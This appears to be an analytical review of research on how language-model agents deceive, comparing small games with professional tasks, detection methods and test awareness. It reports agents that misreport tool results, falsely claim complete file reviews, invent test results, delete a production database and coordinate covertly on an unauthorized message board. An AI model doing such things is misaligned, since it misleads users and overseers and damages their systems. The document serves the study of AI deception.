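No experiment appears to have given a model the same incentives both as a payoff table and as something to infer from the situation. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with 1,532 realistic tasks, each written in two versions. An agent gets tools, files and facts from a professional field such as medicine or finance, and has to produce a report or a piece of code. The neutral version contains routine requirements, and the induced version adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to avoid checks, or a conflict between goals. For example, an editor may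 warn that the agent could be replaced if it misses a deadline. An agent deceives if it misrepresents the facts it has been given, for instance by claiming to have downloaded a file after a tool reported that the file didn't exist.

The average deception rates for nine models were:

| Type of task | Neutral | Induced |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting results | 9.8% | 51.3% |
| Coding | 9.7% | 37.3% |
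| Long workflows | 31.3% | 87.0% |

These pairs show that researchers can also isolate causes outside small games, but some of the inducements are close to instructions. In one task, a department requires the agent to preserve the original conclusion of a claim assessment without reopening the review. An agent that hides contrary evidence may be obeying the department rather than pursuing a goal it inferred.

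Effects measured one at a time also may not add up when combined. In tool-use tasks, each inducement alone increased deception in all nine models. But when Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 an incentive and then added the other three inducements one by one, deception fell from 58.7 to 19.3 percent, while refusals rose from 24.2 to 57 percent. They suggest that the combined inducements made the deceptive purpose more obvious. They tested combinations in only one model and one order, but the result shows that an inducement that increases deception alone can reduce it when added to others.

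Agents that use free language can mislead without stating a clear falsehood. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026), copies of Llama 3.2 played 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us*, in which a few secret impostors try to kill the other players without getting caught. After someone finds a body, the survivors discuss it and vote on whom to eject. A second language model classified 91.2 percent of the deceptive statements as equivocation (vague or noncommittal language that misleads) and only 2.2 percent as outright falsehoods.

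If agents generally mislead by equivocating, a game that offers only a true and a false message will miss most of their deception. However, equivocation was also the most common category among crewmates, who had no secret role to hide, so much of it may be ordinary vagueness. The categories are also hard to apply, as two human coders agreed on only 73 percent of 50 sampled statements.

Milkowski and Weninger found more deceptive language in games with more ejections and interpret this as a response to social pressure. But each ejection requires a meeting in which everyone speaks again, so the number of deceptive statements would rise with the number of meetings even without social pressure. No type of deception reliably predicted who won, so the scarcity of outright lies may show only that lying wouldn't have helped these players. Running the same game once with fixed messages and once with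 free text would isolate the effect of language, but no such experiment with language models seems to exist.

Longer interactions can raise the measured rate of deception even if the agent is no more likely to make a false claim at any point. Suppose each claim an agent makes has an independent 5 percent chance of being false. If one false claim is enough to count as deception, the agent deceives in 5 percent of one-claim games but in 64 percent of conversations with twenty claims. This may explain part of the high rate in long workflows, though they also differ from the shorter tasks in other ways, such as facts that change during the task.

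*LH-Deception* (2025) reports that models with longer interactions deceived more often (correlation 0.72). But models that struggled with the tasks needed more rounds, so the correlation may partly reflect lack of ability. The survey *AI Deception* reserves the term "sustained deception" for a series of signals that keep the receiver's beliefs away from the truth to the sender's benefit. Counting conversations with at least one false claim can't distinguish sustained deception from an isolated lapse.

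### Detection and receivers who can check

Xu and colleagues tested weaker oversight by adding opportunities for deception. In one example, the system checks only that the attachments are complete and relies on the agent's own report of whether it reviewed them. Such opportunities increased deception in tool-use tasks for all nine models. With a small game, researchers could also vary the exact probability of detection and find how high it must be before deception stops.

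Xu and colleagues also suggest that induced deception is less common in coding because tests can expose a false claim. The averages fit this explanation, but Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 deceived in 64 and 68 percent of induced coding tasks and in only 36 percent of induced tool-use tasks. Without inducements, the average rates for coding and tool use were almost equal.

Receivers who can only ask questions may not do much to limit deception. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six language models compete for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played both a client, who saw only the bids, and an auditor, who compared the bids with the profiles. When the prompt didn't mention deception and each bidder submitted one proposal, the models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 percent of sessions.

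In a longer version, bidders could challenge each other's claims over several rounds, and the deception rate was still between 80 and 92 percent. A rival could point out inconsistencies, but neither the rival nor the client could see the private profile. The result is therefore most relevant to settings where nobody can verify the facts before a decision.

It isn't clear that the false claims helped. Explicit permission to deceive raised the rate for single proposals to between 90 and 98 percent, but no model won more than 12 percent of the contracts. Ying and colleagues then let the models reflect on a session and rewrite their own instructions. Qwen3-Max-Preview, which had permission to deceive, went from winning 12 percent of contracts to 56 percent, and also made more false claims. The false claims may have caused the improvement, but reflection could also have made the bids more persuasive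 in other ways.

In a comparison with models guided to stay honest, Ying and colleagues report that deceptive strategies worked better on new tasks than honest ones did. This supports the conclusion that competition can favor deception, at least when the client can't verify a bid. The deception rates depend on a strict criterion, which counts a whole session as deceptive if a long proposal contains a single exaggeration.

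### The same models in a game and in professional tasks

No study seems to have been designed to compare the same models in a small game and an open-ended task. However, four of the models that Casey and colleagues tested also appear in the study by Xu and colleagues. The table gives their deception rates in the original version of the room game and in the professional tasks, with the neutral rate before the induced one:

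| Model | Room game | Tool use | Coding | Long workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 9%, 36% | 20%, 64% | 58%, 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 2%, 37% | 2%, 32% | 2%, 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 11%, 36% | 22%, 68% | 53%, 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% | 5%, 46% | 11%, 27% | 6%, 85% |

Deception in the game would have been a poor predictor of deception in these tasks. Sol deceived in nine games out of ten, yet in the professional tasks it had the lowest rates of deception under neutral conditions of all nine models. Terra was almost always honest in the game, but under inducement it deceived more than the other three in tool use and long workflows.

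This is only a rough comparison, because the two studies define deception differently and silence matters more in the room game. Four models are also too few to estimate a correlation.

Results on one professional task don't predict results on another well either. Under inducement, Terra had the highest deception rate of the four models in long workflows and the lowest in coding. Within the room game, a single announcement reduced Sol's rate from 90 percent to zero. A deception rate seems to describe a model in a particular situation, so making the situation more realistic doesn't by itself make the rate more general.

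### Whether the signs of deception carry over

Even if rates differ, the process that leads to deception could be similar. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) looked for common signs in five environments: a bluffing card game, a maze guide who earns money for each instruction, an investment adviser on commission, a used-car seller, and a job candidate who can invent a better offer. They never asked for deception in the prompts, and they used the hidden facts to determine which answers counted as deceptive.

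The researchers cut off a model's written reasoning after a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations, and recorded how many ended in deception. If adding one sentence raised that share by more than 30 percentage points, they called it a commitment point. For example, a model selling a car might leave open whether to mention a defect until a sentence in which it decides not to. Depending on the model, only 16 to 58 percent of deceptive answers had such a point.

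Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers to find commitment points in four environments and tested them in the fifth. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, classifiers that used the words of the reasoning scored between 0.47 and 0.54, so the wording of deception didn't carry over. Classifiers that used the model's internal activity did better, and the best scored between 0.70 and 0.76, so some internal signs carried over moderately.

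The result that carried over may not be specific to deception. Internal activity also helped classifiers find the points at which a model committed to an honest answer, with similar accuracy, so the classifiers may partly have learned to recognize any firm decision.

A second experiment is a better test of this. The researchers used the card game to select a small share of each model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, then replaced their activity with activity from honest continuations. In the other four environments, this made the deceptive sentence 31 to 77 percent less likely, a larger reduction than from changing randomly chosen heads. Briefly steering one model as it wrote freely had a smaller effect, reducing the deception rate from 63 to 52 percent.

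These results suggest that a cause found in one game can matter in another. They don't yet show that it can matter in open-ended work, because all five environments are small and artificial. Merrill and Srivastava also acknowledge a weakness in the labels, which count any move off the shortest path in the maze as deceptive, even if the guide made a mistake.

Casey and colleagues found that interventions can carry over too. They took two methods for making a model more honest, both developed with scenarios in which models report on themselves, and applied them to Qwen3.6-27B in the room game. Its deception rate fell from 86 percent to zero with the strongest steering of its internal activity, and to 6 percent with additional training. The honest model also did worse in the game. Under the strongest steering, it was alone with food in 27 percent of games, down from 80 percent before the intervention,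 partly because the other players believed its warnings and acted on them.

### When the model recognizes a test

A model may behave differently when it detects a test than when it treats its actions as having real consequences. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that uses a model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. It classified as test-like every prompt in an insider-trading data set and 81 percent of those in a role-playing set, but only 37 percent of those in a set of short prompts that resembled real situations. This shows that many deception tests are easy to tell apart from ordinary use, but it doesn't prove that the model would act differently, because the classifier may have responded to the style of the prompts.

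It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Casey and colleagues expect a model that treats the situation as a possible test to behave less covertly, so their rates would be too low. Claude Opus 5's refusals when several inducements were combined fit this view. But Casey and colleagues also note that a model may give less weight to the consequences of deception if it treats the situation as a game, which would make the rates too high.

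Role-play makes it harder to tell whether results from small games carry over to open-ended agents. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that language models readily play roles, that this makes deception much easier to induce, and that it is unclear whether playing a deceptive character counts as strategic deception. A prompt about death rooms and secret knowledge may lead a model to play a part. An experimenter could test for this by keeping the game's payoffs but presenting it as an ordinary scheduling problem, with one bad time slot in place of the death room. A large change in the deception rate would show that the story affected the model's behavior.

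Reports from actual use avoid the artificial setting but provide less control. Xu and colleagues cite a user's report that a coding agent from Replit invented data and test results to hide its failures, and also deleted a production database. Casey and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the Hugging Face platform in July 2026. The agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation, but the attack reached a real company. About 1,200 of them worked together through an unauthorized message board, and some tried out ways to conceal where their solutions came from.

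These cases are evidence that agents can mislead people outside small games. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many comparable agents reported honestly. The four misattributions that Shkolnikov describes could also apply to these cases, since mistakes and random sampling can produce false reports in real use as easily as in tests.

### The argument from ecological validity

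*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes the trade-off between control and realism in terms of internal and ecological validity. A study has internal validity if its design supports its conclusion about what caused the result, and ecological validity if the result also holds in natural settings. The paper rates two deceptive game-playing programs, one for hidden-role games and one for Liar's Poker, as having high internal validity but almost no ecological validity. Both programs depend on a fixed set of legal moves and known players, which real deception doesn't provide.

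They consider other games more realistic. A program trained to play the hidden-role game Werewolf deceives in ordinary language, so the same training method could produce agents that deceive people in online chats. They make a similar point about Cicero, a program that negotiates with people in the strategy game Diplomacy. Its designers trained it to be largely honest, but it withheld messages that would have revealed its hostile plans.

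This argument is meant to classify how dangerous deception research is, so it concerns whether a deceptive program could work elsewhere, not whether a finding about the program holds elsewhere. A poker program can't sell a used car, but poker players and car sellers may both mislead when the other side can't see what they know. The evidence is also limited to the researchers' own assessment of eight published projects. They did not test whether any program still deceived in a new setting.

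The objection that results from small games don't carry over is strong for robots with blue lights or programs that learn from a table of estimates, because their signals mean nothing outside the game. It is weaker for language models, since the model that plays Matching Pennies can also write a financial report without adaptation. Whether it will deceive in both has to be tested, because the deception rates of Sol and Terra vary.

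*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a more realistic test of deception in software development, also leaves open whether its results would hold in longer workflows where models can gather evidence and revise their decisions.

Some richer settings also share the usual advantages of small games. Some open-ended tasks allow exact labels. Casey and colleagues cite an experiment by Smyth and colleagues in which agents had to review a set of files. In most runs the agents skipped some files, and in most of those runs they falsely claimed a complete review or concealed the gap. The experimenter can settle such a case by checking which files the agent opened. Xu and colleagues use paired tasks to isolate causes. Richer games can now be repeated cheaply too, since judging all 392 room games again costs about 35 dollars.

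Labels are less certain when another model has to interpret free text. Xu and colleagues used Claude Fable 5 as their judge, and its verdicts matched human reviewers' in 97 of 100 sampled cases. But three of the nine models it judged were also Claude models, and 100 cases are too few to rule out a small bias in their favor.

In a small game with a payoff table and a known receiver, an experimenter can calculate exactly how much a model gains by deceiving, and can then increase that gain until the model stops telling the truth. This advantage is the hardest to reproduce outside small games. When an agent in a long workflow hides an error, an experimenter can see that its report is false but usually can't calculate how much it would have lost by being honest.
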